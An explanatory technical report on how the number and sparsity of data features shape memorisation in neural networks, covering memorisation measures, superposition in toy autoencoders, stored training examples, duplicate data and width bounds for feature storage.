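# How the number and sparsity of features affect what neural networks memorise

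## What do memorisation, feature count and feature sparsity mean?

In machine learning, memorisation is the storage of individual training examples in a model's parameters. Generalisation is the learning of patterns that hold across many examples and carry over to new ones. Neural networks do both. Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its error on a set of examples, and both memorisation and generalisation can reduce that error. For example, a network that classifies photographs can improve by learning what dogs look like or by storing the label of each photograph in the set. Several theories link the balance between the two to how many distinct properties the examples have, how rarely each property appears, how many examples there are, and how much capacity the network has.

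A model's output alone often doesn't show whether the model has memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) gives the example of a training text that asks for $2^{100}$ and supplies the answer. A language model that later produces all 31 digits may have stored the answer, or it may be able to calculate it.

### Features and the data matrix

"Feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and is written with one of them in mind, which is roughly a property of the input that would have its own neuron (a single unit) in a sufficiently large network. Most theories avoid this problem by using synthetic data, where the features are known because the experimenter put them there. A feature is then one coordinate of the data, a property that an example can have or lack. Here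 are five photographs and six features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

| | Photo A | Photo B | Photo C | Photo D | Photo E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| snow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bicycle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| beach | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| night | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| rain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number of rows is the feature count, $n = 6$, and the number of columns is the dataset size, $T = 5$. Ten of the thirty cells hold a 1, so the average feature frequency is $p = 1/3$ and the feature sparsity, the probability that a given feature is absent, is $S = 1 - p = 2/3$. Each photograph has $k = 2$ active features. The network's hidden width, $m$, is the number of dimensions in the layer through which the data must pass. A network with $m = 2$ has to compress each column of six numbers into two.

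These quantities are not all free. An example has $n$ opportunities to contain a feature, each with probability $p$, and expected values add up, so the average number of active features is

$$k = np,$$

here $6 \times 1/3 = 2$. The features need not be independent for this to hold. If their frequencies differ, $k$ is the sum of the separate frequencies. If they are independent and equally frequent, the share of examples with exactly $j$ active features is $\binom{n}{j}p^{j}S^{n-j}$, and Elhage and colleagues use this binomial expansion to split a network's error into the part from examples with one active feature, the part from examples with two, and so on.

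Since $k = np$, an experimenter can choose any two of $n$, $p$ and $k$, and the third follows. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) used synthetic data with $n = 10{,}000$ and $S = 0.999$, which makes $k = 10$. Marius Hobbhahn, who replicated the work, used a tenth as many features and made each one ten times as frequent. This kept $k$ at 10 but increased the overlap between examples. Two independent examples share $np^2 = kp$ features on average, which is 0.01 in the original data and 0.1 in the replication. A claim that "sparser features" cause some effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether $n$ or $k$ was held fixed. Lowering $p$ with $n$ fixed means fewer features in each example, while lowering it with $k$ fixed means more features in total and less overlap between examples. The dataset size $T$ can be chosen independently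 of these quantities, and each feature appears in training $Tp$ times on average.

### Other things called sparsity

Feature sparsity is a property of the data, but sparsity can also describe the activity inside a network. A layer's activity is sparse if only a few of its units respond to any one example. Either kind of sparsity can occur without the other. Suppose a layer with two units represents five features as five directions spaced evenly around a circle. However rare the features are, a single active one will usually make both units nonzero, so the layer's activity is not sparse. Conversely, Henighan and colleagues describe a naive way for a language model to memorise text, using a lookup table with one neuron for each stored sequence. Each neuron would fire only for its own sequence, so the activity would be sparse even if every word in the sequence were common.

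In a third sense of sparsity, an example lies in a sparse region if few training examples resemble it. This report calls this local data sparsity. It is central to the theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), where the most important cases are singletons, the only examples in the dataset from their subpopulation, such as the only image of a bird species from an unusual angle. For text, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, counted two documents as near-duplicates if their normalised edit similarity was above 0.7. About 38,000 of 2.01 million news articles had at least one near-duplicate.

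Rare features tend to make examples less alike, as the overlap of $kp$ shows, but the rarity of an example's features doesn't determine how similar it is to other examples. A new photograph of a dog at night would combine two of the more common features in the table and still match none of its columns. Conversely, Zhang and colleagues found many Wikipedia articles built on one template, each stating that some place is an unincorporated community in some county of Virginia. The name of the place may occur almost nowhere else, yet the article is nearly identical to many others.

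### Three ways to measure memorisation

Feldman defines memorisation by what happens when an example is missing. Write $D$ for the dataset, $x_i$ for an example and $y_i$ for its label, and let $h_D$ be a model trained on $D$. The memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h_D(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h_{D \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i],$$

where $D \setminus i$ is the dataset without example $i$ and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. If models that saw a photograph label it correctly 95% of the time, and models that did not see it manage 20%, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible cut-off. A score near zero is ambiguous, since the other data may suffice to predict the example, or the model may fail on it even after training on it. Zhang and colleagues met the second case among their hardest texts.

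Applying the definition directly would require retraining many times without each example. Zhang and colleagues approximated this by training 400 language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so each document was in the training set of roughly 100 models and missing from that of roughly 300. They measured each model's accuracy at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the document, instead of whether it predicted a correct label. They then subtracted the average for models trained without the document from the average for models trained with it, and called the difference counterfactual memorization.

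Extraction works on a single trained model. The tester prompts the model with the start of a passage from its training data, commonly 50 tokens, and checks whether the model's continuation exactly matches the text that follows. In the simplest version, the model picks its most probable token at every step, and the result is yes or no. A finer version computes the probability of the true continuation by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in it.

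The yes-or-no test gives more false positives when the required match is short. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the test on the open model OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. For continuations of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The later passages, which it could not have memorised, implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, about a quarter of the first figure. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The researchers conclude that a claim of memorisation needs a matched control, meaning that the passage's probability must exceed a threshold set by the probabilities of comparable text from outside the training set.

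That comparison also identifies memorised text that a model would almost never output. For 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B gave the true continuation a higher probability than it gave to any passage of the control, a later novel by the same author with its quotations of older text removed. Only 12.3% of the book would appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A continuation with probability $10^{-21}$ can count as memorised under this test, but a tester would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it.

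Morris and colleagues distrust extraction altogether, on the ground that a tester can coax a language model into producing almost any string. They count bits instead. A standard compression scheme, arithmetic coding, can encode a text to which a model gives probability $q$ in about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a model that predicts a text well also compresses it well. Their measure, which they call unintended memorization, asks how many bits the trained model saves beyond a reference model that stands for the general pattern. With $q_{\text{ref}}$ and $q_{\text{model}}$ for the two probabilities, the encoder uses whichever is larger, and the estimate becomes

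$$-\log_2 q_{\text{ref}} + \log_2 \max(q_{\text{model}}, q_{\text{ref}}) = \max\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{q_{\text{model}}}{q_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

If the reference model gives a passage probability $2^{-100}$ and the trained model gives it $2^{-20}$, the trained model stores 80 bits about that passage. Correctly answering "What is $2^{100}$?" adds no bits if the reference model can do the arithmetic too. Summing the bits over a dataset gives the total that a model has stored, and the same paper uses this total to estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

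Cooper and colleagues reply that the objection to extraction goes too far. A prompt that can make the model repeat any text will also make it repeat the control text, which raises the threshold and prevents a false claim of memorisation. They add that some of the text sceptics treat as unseen has near-duplicates in the training data. Their reply seems right, but they concede the main point that producing a string does not by itself prove the model memorised it.

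### The repeated passage

Suppose a Bible verse appears in 200 documents of a training set, and the trained model, given the preceding verse, continues with this one with probability 0.9. The verse is memorised under the extraction definition. But its memorisation score is about zero, because a model retrained without one of those documents would still be trained on the other 199 and make the same prediction. The number of bits memorised depends on the reference model. Morris and colleagues used a large model trained on a much wider body of text that included the smaller model's data. Such a reference would predict the verse about as well as the smaller model, leaving almost no bits to count. A reference trained on English text without the verse might give it probability $2^{-120}$, and the smaller model would then count as memorising about 120 bits.

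Real data show the same pattern as these invented numbers. Among the 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and the memorisation score. By contrast, measures based on what a model generates rise with repetition. Part of the negative correlation comes from the method. If each model is trained on a random quarter of the data, a model that wasn't trained on a document with ten near-duplicates would still have been trained on at least one of the ten about 94% of the time.

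Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) ruled out that explanation in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* and still found a reversal. They trained the model Mistral-7B on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequency. When they measured recall, which counts a string as memorised once the model's error on it falls below a fixed level, the model memorised the most common string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the other two after 10 and 12. When they instead compared the model with a second one whose training data contained no copy of the string, the order was the opposite. The most common string used the most common rules of the grammar, so the second model already predicted it fairly well, and the first had to predict it even better for the string to count as memorised. The order was not the same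 in every language they tried.

It is disputed whether the verse is a memorised example or a real feature of the data. The argument for calling it a feature is that another document from the same source might quote it, so knowing the verse lowers the error on new text as well as old. The verse is a row of the data matrix with $p = 200/T$. Common three-word phrases are also rows, and hardly anyone would say that a model that knows them has memorised its training set. Zhang and colleagues lean towards calling the verse a feature. They compare familiar phrases and public facts to human semantic memory, which they want a model to have, and they designed their score to filter out such "common" memorisation.

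Knowledge of grammar and theology would not be enough to produce the verse's exact wording. To recite it, the network has to recognise one particular run of words and produce another, which is what people ordinarily mean by knowing something by heart. Repeated text is not necessarily valuable, since spam is also repeated across the web. When measuring memorisation, Cooper and colleagues count near-duplicates as training data. When a recent novel in their control set quoted Poe's "The Raven", they removed the quotations because the model had probably seen them.

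The score depends largely on what one removes from the training set. Removing one document gives a score of zero, while removing all 200 will probably give a large one. Removing everything in biblical English will also make the model worse on the verse, but for a different reason, because the model has lost a general pattern. It is not obvious where memorisation stops as more text is removed. For questions about frequency, it is more useful to treat the verse as a rare feature, because a passage that occurs once is then the extreme case, with a frequency of $1/T$ in the training set. But then anyone who says that repetition raises or lowers memorisation has to specify the measure.

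### Superposition and interference

A network with fewer dimensions than the data have features can still represent more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. This is superposition. Elhage and colleagues study it in a small network that compresses an example $x$ into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and tries to rebuild it as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, $b$ is a constant offset, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. With $b = 0$ and directions of length one, the reading of feature $i$ before the ReLU is

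$$W_i \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions are not at right angles to $W_i$.

Two features fit on a line if they point in opposite directions, $W = [1, -1]$. If only the first is active, at 0.8, then $h = 0.8$ and the readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the second into 0, so the network rebuilds the example perfectly. If the second feature is also active, at 0.5, then $h = 0.3$, and the network returns 0.3 for the first and 0 for the second.

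A plane can hold three unit directions at 120 degrees to one another, where the dot product of any two is $-1/2$. If one feature is active at strength 1, the readings are $1, -1/2, -1/2$, and the ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero. If two features are active at strength 1, each reduces the other's reading to $1/2$. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel, so $h$ is zero and the example is lost.

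Sparsity determines whether this trade-off is worthwhile. If each of the three features has frequency 0.3, about 33% of the examples with any active feature have two or more, and these features interfere with each other. At a frequency of 0.01, the figure is 1%. The ReLU matters as much as sparsity. Without it, the readings of $-1/2$ would remain as errors even when only one feature is active, and a purely linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

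Each corner of the triangle can be the direction for a property that many examples share or for one whole training example. Henighan and colleagues call the first a generalising feature and the second a data-point feature. Data-point features are ideally suited to superposition because each is active on only one of the $T$ training examples, and no two are active at the same time.

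## How can a network store whole examples instead of features?

Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic found data-point features by training the small autoencoder described above on a limited number of examples. Elhage and colleagues had trained the same kind of network on unlimited fresh examples, where memorising one is useless because it never appears again. With a fixed training set, a network can lower its error either by learning features or by storing examples. The result can be plotted when the hidden layer has two dimensions.

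### The experiment

The network has the form given earlier, $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$. The data have $n = 10{,}000$ features and sparsity $S = 0.999$, so about ten features are active in each example. Each active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, and the researchers then scaled every example to length one. With $m = 2$ hidden dimensions, the matrix $W$ has 20,000 entries and $b$ has 10,000. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, weighting all features equally.

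Such a narrow network is hard to train. Henighan and colleagues made 50,000 updates, each computed from the whole training set. They raised the learning rate (the step size) to 0.001 and then lowered it to zero. In some experiments they trained several networks from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest training error. They report that the networks were much less sensitive to these choices when $m$ was above 3.

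When the training set is small, the columns of $W$, which are the directions for the 10,000 features, form a messy scatter when plotted. But the hidden vectors $h_i = WX_i$, where $X_i$ is the $i$-th training example, form a regular polygon with one corner for each example. Five examples make a pentagon and ten make a decagon. Henighan and colleagues conclude that these networks overfit by storing data points, rather than features, in superposition.

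They also measured how much of the hidden layer each example takes up. The dimensionality of example $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{h_i \cdot h_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} (u_i \cdot h_j)^2}.$$

Here $u_i$ has length one and points the same way as $h_i$. The sum covers the whole training set, including example $i$ itself. An example whose direction is at right angles to all the others has dimensionality 1. Two examples with the same hidden vector have 1/2 each, if the rest are at right angles to them. In a regular polygon with $T \geq 3$ corners, all at distance $r$ from the centre, the sum is

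$$\sum_{j=0}^{T-1} r^2\cos^2(2\pi j/T) = \frac{r^2T}{2},$$

so each example has dimensionality $2/T$, which is $m/T$. In a pentagon that is 0.4. The measured values followed $m/T$ as long as the training set was small.

Replacing the hidden vectors with the columns of $W$ gives the dimensionality of a feature, which was low for small training sets. This reversed with thousands of examples, when five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the other 9,995.

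### Why rare features make examples easy to store

Data-point features work best when the training examples are at right angles to one another, and examples with no active feature in common always are. If features are independent, two examples share none of them with probability

$$(1 - p^2)^n \approx e^{-np^2}.$$

The exponent contains the average overlap from the first section, $np^2 = 0.01$, so the probability that two examples share no features is about 0.99. The other 1% of pairs usually share only one of the roughly ten features in each example, so they are still nearly perpendicular.

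The probability that two examples share no features depends on $n$ as well as $p$. If $k$ stays at 10, this probability is about 0.90 with 1,000 features, 0.37 with 100 features, and 0.003 with 20 features. Overlap also matters more across a whole training set than for a single pair. If about 1% of pairs overlap, the expected number of overlaps is 0.45 among the 45 pairs in a set of 10 examples. A set of 100 examples has 4,950 pairs and about 49 expected overlaps, so the average example shares a feature with about one other.

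The large number of features is also meant to give each example more than one active feature. If each example had only one, storing the example would be the same as learning the feature, and the experiment couldn't distinguish them. Henighan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the set-up to produce the most extreme version of the effect.

The table of photographs in the first section gives a small case. Photo A contains a dog and a beach, photo B snow and night, and photo C a bicycle and rain, so the three have no feature in common. Scaled to length one, each has two entries of 0.707. A network with two hidden dimensions can place $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_C$ at 120 degrees to one another, with length one and $b = 0$. The simplest matrix that sends each photo to its place is

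$$W = h_AX_A^{T} + h_BX_B^{T} + h_CX_C^{T}.$$

The columns for dog and beach are then both $0.707\,h_A$. When photo A comes in, the hidden vector is $h_A$, the dog and beach readings are both 0.707, and the ReLU removes the negative readings for everything else. The network rebuilds all three photos without error.

The network does badly on other photos because it can only return a blend of the photos it has stored. A photo with only a dog produces the hidden vector $0.707\,h_A$, and the network returns 0.5 for dog and 0.5 for beach. Photo D, which has a dog and rain, produces $0.5h_A + 0.5h_C$. The network then returns about 0.18 each for dog, beach, bicycle and rain, though the beach and the bicycle aren't in the photo.

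It's debatable whether this solution counts as a failure to generalise. Photos A, B and C could come from six separate features, but three features explain them equally well and more simply, if dogs appear only with beaches. The three-feature solution is wrong because the experimenter generates new photos from six separate features. Henighan and colleagues generated their examples from 10,000 independent features, and the networks that had learned features had a lower error on new examples generated the same way.

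### The cost of a larger polygon

Three directions fit easily in a plane, but the directions to a polygon's corners get closer together as the number of corners grows. The following calculation shows what a network would need to rebuild $T$ examples perfectly, assuming that they have length one, share no features, and are represented by evenly spaced points on a circle of radius $r$. Trained networks need not use exactly the weights in this calculation.

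As before, let $W = \sum_i h_iX_i^{T}$. Take a feature that belongs to example $i$ and has strength $a$ there, and set its bias to $-ca$, where $c$ is a number to be found. When example $j$ comes in, the reading of that feature before the ReLU is

$$a\,(h_i \cdot h_j - c).$$

For $j = i$ this must equal $a$, so $r^2 - c = 1$. For every other example it must be zero or less, so that the ReLU removes it. The nearest neighbour on the circle is the hardest to remove, and it requires $r^2\cos(2\pi/T) \leq c$. Combining the two conditions gives the smallest possible radius:

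$$r^2 = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(2\pi/T)}.$$

The size of $W$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is then $r\sqrt{T}$. The size of $b$ is $(r^2 - 1)\sqrt{T}$ for $T \geq 4$.

| Examples $T$ | Squared hidden length $r^2$ | Size of $W$ | Size of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| 30 | 45.8 | 37 | 245 |
| 100 | 507 | 225 | 5,058 |

For large $T$, $r^2$ is close to $T^2/20$, and the sum of the squared weights is close to $T^3/20$. Storing twice as many examples therefore takes about eight times as much squared weight.

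The networks that Henighan and colleagues trained partly match this calculation. The lengths of their hidden vectors and the sizes of $W$ and $b$ all rose with $T$ at first. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and published his results alongside the original paper. He found that $b$ was smaller than $W$ for the smallest training sets and larger than $W$ for somewhat bigger ones. In the calculation, $b$ overtakes $W$ at $T = 7$. But the calculated lengths keep growing, whereas the measured ones peaked near $T = 30$ and then fell rapidly. The networks therefore can't have been using the perfect scheme beyond that point.

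Weight decay is one reason to expect a limit, because it shrinks every parameter a little at each update and so makes large weights harder to maintain. The length of training may matter more. AdamW, the training method, normally moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and the learning rates over this schedule add up to about 25, so a parameter can normally move by about 25 at most. A feature of strength 0.5 needs a bias of about −22 when $T = 30$, which is just within that range, and about −250 when $T = 100$, which is far outside it. That could explain why the lengths stop growing near 30, but it's a guess from the settings, and Jermyn's biases peaked about three times higher than the original ones.

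Numerical precision sets a higher limit. At $T = 100$, the network has to subtract about 506 from about 507 to get 1 for the right example, and 506 from 506 to get 0 for its neighbours. The difference between 1 and 0 stays the same as the numbers being subtracted grow. Computers commonly store numbers with a relative rounding error of up to $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so the rounding error would be as large as this difference at about $T = 18{,}000$. Henighan and colleagues state that, with infinite precision, their network could memorise any number of examples that have length one and are at right angles to each other.

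The radius $r$ grows with $T$ only because the network has to silence the wrong examples. If it only had to give the right example the highest reading, a circle of radius one would do for any $T$. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein tried something close to this with features instead of examples. They removed the ReLU and counted only the error on one target feature. With 100 features in two dimensions, one network gave 31 of them the highest reading when each was active alone, and getting more than 50 was fairly easy with sparser data. A commenter who had tried similar measures of error at Apollo, an AI safety group, replied that ignoring the inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy. That objection is fair if a later layer has to use all the readings. But if only the highest reading matters, as when a model picks its most probable next word, the easier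 task may be closer to what the network has to do.

Henighan and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to produce the polygon, and the hidden vectors instead settled on two circles of different radii that never merged. The network can read a point on the smaller circle only if a straight line separates it from all the other points, so these networks left wide gaps where the two circles met.

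### What happens when an example repeats

So far every training example has appeared once. Real datasets contain duplicates, and Henighan and colleagues suggested that Jermyn study their effect. He trained networks on $T = 30{,}000$ examples, enough for them to learn features. Without repetition, such a network arranges five features in a pentagon. When Jermyn included one example five times, the network stored that example and only four features. Each additional repeated example displaced another feature. When he repeated more than five examples, the network stored five of them and no features.

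The rest of the dataset probably explains why the hidden layer has only five places here when it could hold a much larger polygon before. In the small training sets, a stored example had to stay inactive on a few dozen others. Here it must stay inactive on nearly 30,000, many of which share one of its features.

An example that appeared only two or three times had no such effect. Jermyn gives a rough argument for where the threshold should be. Suppose active features have typical strength $A$. A feature appears $Tp$ times in the dataset, so learning it perfectly lowers the total error by about $ATp$. An example contains $np$ active features, so if it appears $R$ times, storing it lowers the total error by about $RAnp$. Storing the example is worth more when

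$$R > \frac{T}{n}.$$

In the experiment above, $T/n = 3$, which fits the result that five copies were enough and two or three were not. Jermyn also varied $T$ and $R$ in two set-ups, one with the original data and one with a tenth as many features, each ten times as frequent. The networks needed more than $T/n$ copies to store an example when $T/n$ was small, but at larger values the boundary between stored and unstored examples was near $R = 0.4\,T/n$. The results were noisy, and Jermyn tested for storage roughly, by checking whether the repeated example ranked in the top 0.1% by dimensionality.

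The feature frequency $p$ cancels out of the inequality, and Jermyn describes the threshold as independent of sparsity. That is true if $n$ is fixed. If $k$ is fixed instead, making features rarer means adding more of them, and the threshold falls. Storing an example with ten active features lets the network reconstruct all ten at once, so the example has to recur only about a tenth as often as a single feature does ($T/n = Tp/k$).

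Whether a network stores a repeated example can also change during training. Near the threshold, Jermyn saw networks that stored the example for a while and then lost it. With unrepeated data, he saw some networks briefly learn features but lose them by the end of training.

### Reading stored examples from the weights

In the two-dimensional autoencoder, anyone who has the training set can compute the hidden vectors and see the polygon. Finding stored examples in other networks is harder. Hobbhahn looked for them in two networks that more closely resemble parts of a language model. One was an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has a ReLU between two separate weight matrices. The other was an output layer, which has to give the correct answer the highest score instead of rebuilding the input.

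The simplest MLPs were directly readable. When each input had a single active feature and no noise, the two matrices worked like a dictionary, in which the first matrix detected an input and the second produced the matching output. The first bias raised the hidden units' activity just above zero so that the ReLU didn't remove it. The dictionary was still readable in a network with 20 inputs and 10 hidden units, and in one where some inputs were the exact opposites of others.

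Hobbhahn's method stopped working when examples had several features and could share them. One network with two hidden dimensions learned 500 examples with about ten active features each. It got every training example right and every test example wrong, so it had memorised the training examples. The columns of the first matrix formed a square, the hidden vectors formed a shape like a rose, and the columns of the second matrix formed a circle. Hobbhahn worked out how each hidden vector produced the right output from the circle, but he couldn't fully explain why the square was a good way to produce the rose. He found no general way to turn such weights back into a readable list of examples.

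He also found that the angles between hidden vectors do not always show whether a network has memorised its examples. The vectors spread out evenly in an autoencoder that has stored its examples, but in one of his networks trained to pick the right output, they all pointed in almost the same direction even though the network had memorised its training data perfectly.

Chris Olah, one of the authors of the original paper, tried a measure that could work when examples also activate shared features. Instead of fixing the direction at $u_i$, his measure searches for the direction $v$ in which the example stands out most:

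$$D_i^{*} = \max_v \frac{(v \cdot h_i)^2}{\sum_j (v \cdot h_j)^2}.$$

In the polygon this gives the same answer as before, $2/T$. Olah applied it to a network with 512 hidden units that classifies MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Most images had similar values, but a few had values almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. He was tempted to regard them as memorised but called the evidence far from conclusive.

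In *More findings on maximal data dimension*, Hobbhahn reproduced the curve but found that it looked almost the same in a network with random weights, before any training. The ranking of the images also changed little during training. An untrained network can't have memorised anything, so a high value alone isn't evidence of storage.

If the hidden vectors span the space, the maximum equals $h_i^{T}\left(\sum_j h_jh_j^{T}\right)^{-1}h_i$, which statisticians call leverage. It measures how unusual a vector is among the others. An odd-looking digit is likely to produce an unusual hidden vector, and so high leverage, even when the weights are random. Detecting memorisation would require showing that training raised the value, or that the network treats the image differently from a similar one outside the training set.

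### Scaled inputs and wider layers

Scaling every example to length one ensures that a network doesn't reduce its error more by storing longer examples. Before scaling, an example with fifteen active features has about three times the squared length of one with five. If the network outputs zero for an example, its error equals the example's squared length, so storing the longer one would reduce the error more. When Hobbhahn left his images of digits unscaled, digits with thick strokes received high values of $D^{*}$ simply because more of their pixels were active.

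Henighan and colleagues mention that one could also handle unequal examples by using separate matrices for compressing and rebuilding. The hidden vectors would then generally differ in length and wouldn't form perfect polygons. They think this setup is probably closer to most real networks. The polygons are therefore weaker evidence about real networks than the more general finding that a network can give an example its own direction.

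Most of the growth in the table above comes from crowding the examples into two dimensions, and a wider network would usually need smaller weights. With $m = 50$, a network could place 100 examples at the two ends of 50 perpendicular axes, so that every pair of hidden vectors is either perpendicular or opposite. It could then rebuild all 100 examples with $r^2 = 1$ and no bias, compared with $r^2 = 507$ in the plane.

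A hidden layer with at least as many units as there are examples doesn't need superposition at all. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed an autoencoder of this kind. It receives an example with random noise added and has to return the clean version, which is how diffusion models, a common type of image generator, learn to produce images. Its hidden units pass through a ReLU. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the training error has a local minimum at which each stored example occupies one column of the weight matrix. For examples of length one, noise of size $\sigma$ and no weight decay, that column is

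$$\frac{X_i}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}.$$

It is a slightly shrunken copy of the example, and its length doesn't depend on $T$. When the network receives a stored example, one hidden unit responds strongly and the others hardly respond. This is the lookup table that Henighan and colleagues considered too wasteful for a language model.

The proof requires every pair of examples to have a negative dot product. Examples made only of zeros and positive numbers, like those in the toy autoencoder, can't meet that condition, although Zhang, Li and colleagues report that similar conclusions hold more generally. Training could stop at a local minimum, but the proof doesn't show that it gets there. The researchers used photographs of faces to check that training reaches something like that minimum. After training on five faces, the columns of the matrix looked like those faces, but after training on 10,000,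 they captured patterns common to many faces.

The same analysis shows that when some images are duplicated and the rest form large groups of varied examples, there is a local minimum in which some columns store the duplicates and the others capture the groups' patterns. Jermyn found the same mixture in a network with two hidden dimensions, so it doesn't seem to be limited to very narrow layers.

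Neither result shows that stored examples would be easy to find in a large network. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) suggests that memorisation in larger models is hard to pinpoint and probably spread over many weights, although some directions linked to recitation can be traced to particular early or late layers. The benefit of sparsity is less certain outside the toy autoencoder, where rare features help by keeping examples nearly at right angles to each other. For deeper ReLU networks, *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) relates the size needed for memorisation to how far apart the examples are, but leaves open whether inputs with few nonzero coordinates would allow a smaller network.

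## How many features fit in a network, and which rare ones are kept?

A network has to fit whatever it stores, whether examples or shared features, into the same hidden layer. Features can share dimensions with little interference only if they rarely occur together. The number of features that fit therefore depends on their sparsity as well as the layer's width. When not all of them fit, the trained network represents some better than others.

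### When sharing a dimension pays

Elhage and colleagues mapped the trade-off with two features and one hidden dimension. They gave each feature an importance, a weight on its squared error during training. The first feature had importance 1, and they varied the importance $I$ of the second from 0.1 to 10. They varied the frequency $p$ of both features from 1 to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest error and averaged the rest.

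The network can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions, $W = [1, -1]$. The errors are easy to calculate if each active feature takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network that ignores the second feature does best by always returning that feature's average, which leaves an error equal to the feature's variance:

$$L_{\text{ignore}} = I\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

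A network that stores both makes an error only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. Each reading is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, as in the earlier example with 0.8 and 0.5. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so

$$L_{\text{share}} = \frac{(1 + I)\,p^2}{6}.$$

If the two features are equally important, sharing gives four times the error of ignoring one feature when $p = 1$, but only about a hundredth of the error of ignoring one when $p = 0.01$. The errors are equal at $p = 4/7$. If the second feature has importance 0.1, sharing is worthwhile only below $p = 0.16$, because each collision also damages the more important feature. A trained network can adjust its bias and the lengths of its directions, which may move these boundaries somewhat.

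The trained networks switched abruptly from one solution to another, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. According to the formulas, this happens because each solution has its own error curve, and the best weights jump from $[1, 0]$ to $[1, -1]$ where two curves cross.

The ReLU is essential here. When two features share one dimension, the fraction of each feature's variance that a ReLU fails to recover approaches zero as the features become rarer, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains (Shi, Li et al., 2026). In the calculation above, that fraction is about $p/2$. A linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

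Larger networks behave similarly. With 20 features of decreasing importance and five hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network kept the five most important features when all were dense. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in opposite pairs, starting with the less important ones. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, each learned feature took up half a dimension on average over a wide range of sparsity. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features learned.

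In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues changed the frequency of a single feature. Five features with $p = 0.05$ form a pentagon in two dimensions. When they made one of the five rarer, the other four moved closer to it. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. So more features fit when all of them become rarer, but the network can stop representing a feature that becomes rarer than the rest.

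### How many dimensions are needed

Suppose at most $k$ of $n$ features are active in any input, each with a value between −1 and 1. Let the hidden vector be the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The width needed to recover the values depends on the method used to read them from the vector.

A width of order $k\log(n/k)$ is enough if any method may be used to read the features from the hidden vector. This is a classical result in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the same hidden vector. With suitable feature directions, this recovers every input exactly, but it requires solving a new optimisation problem for each input.

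A neuron in the next layer can't do that, because it starts by taking a dot product with a fixed direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how wide a layer must be to recover each feature's value this way, to within $\epsilon$ on every allowed input. They prove that a width of order $k^2\log n$ is enough and that at least order $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary, provided $n$ is large enough relative to $k$.

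The following values are for a million features. They omit constant factors, some of which depend on $\epsilon$, so only the growth from one column to the next is meaningful.

| Reading | Formula | $k = 10$ | $k = 20$ | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | $k\ln(n/k)$ | 115 | 216 | 1.9 times |
| Linear, necessary | $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(n/k)$ | 500 | 1,445 | 2.9 times |
| Linear, sufficient | $k^2\ln n$ | 1,382 | 5,526 | 4.0 times |

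Linear reading needs much more extra width when the number of active features, $k$, doubles than when the total number of features, $n$, does. If $k$ stays fixed, going from a million features to a trillion only doubles the sufficient width, because $n$ appears only inside a logarithm.

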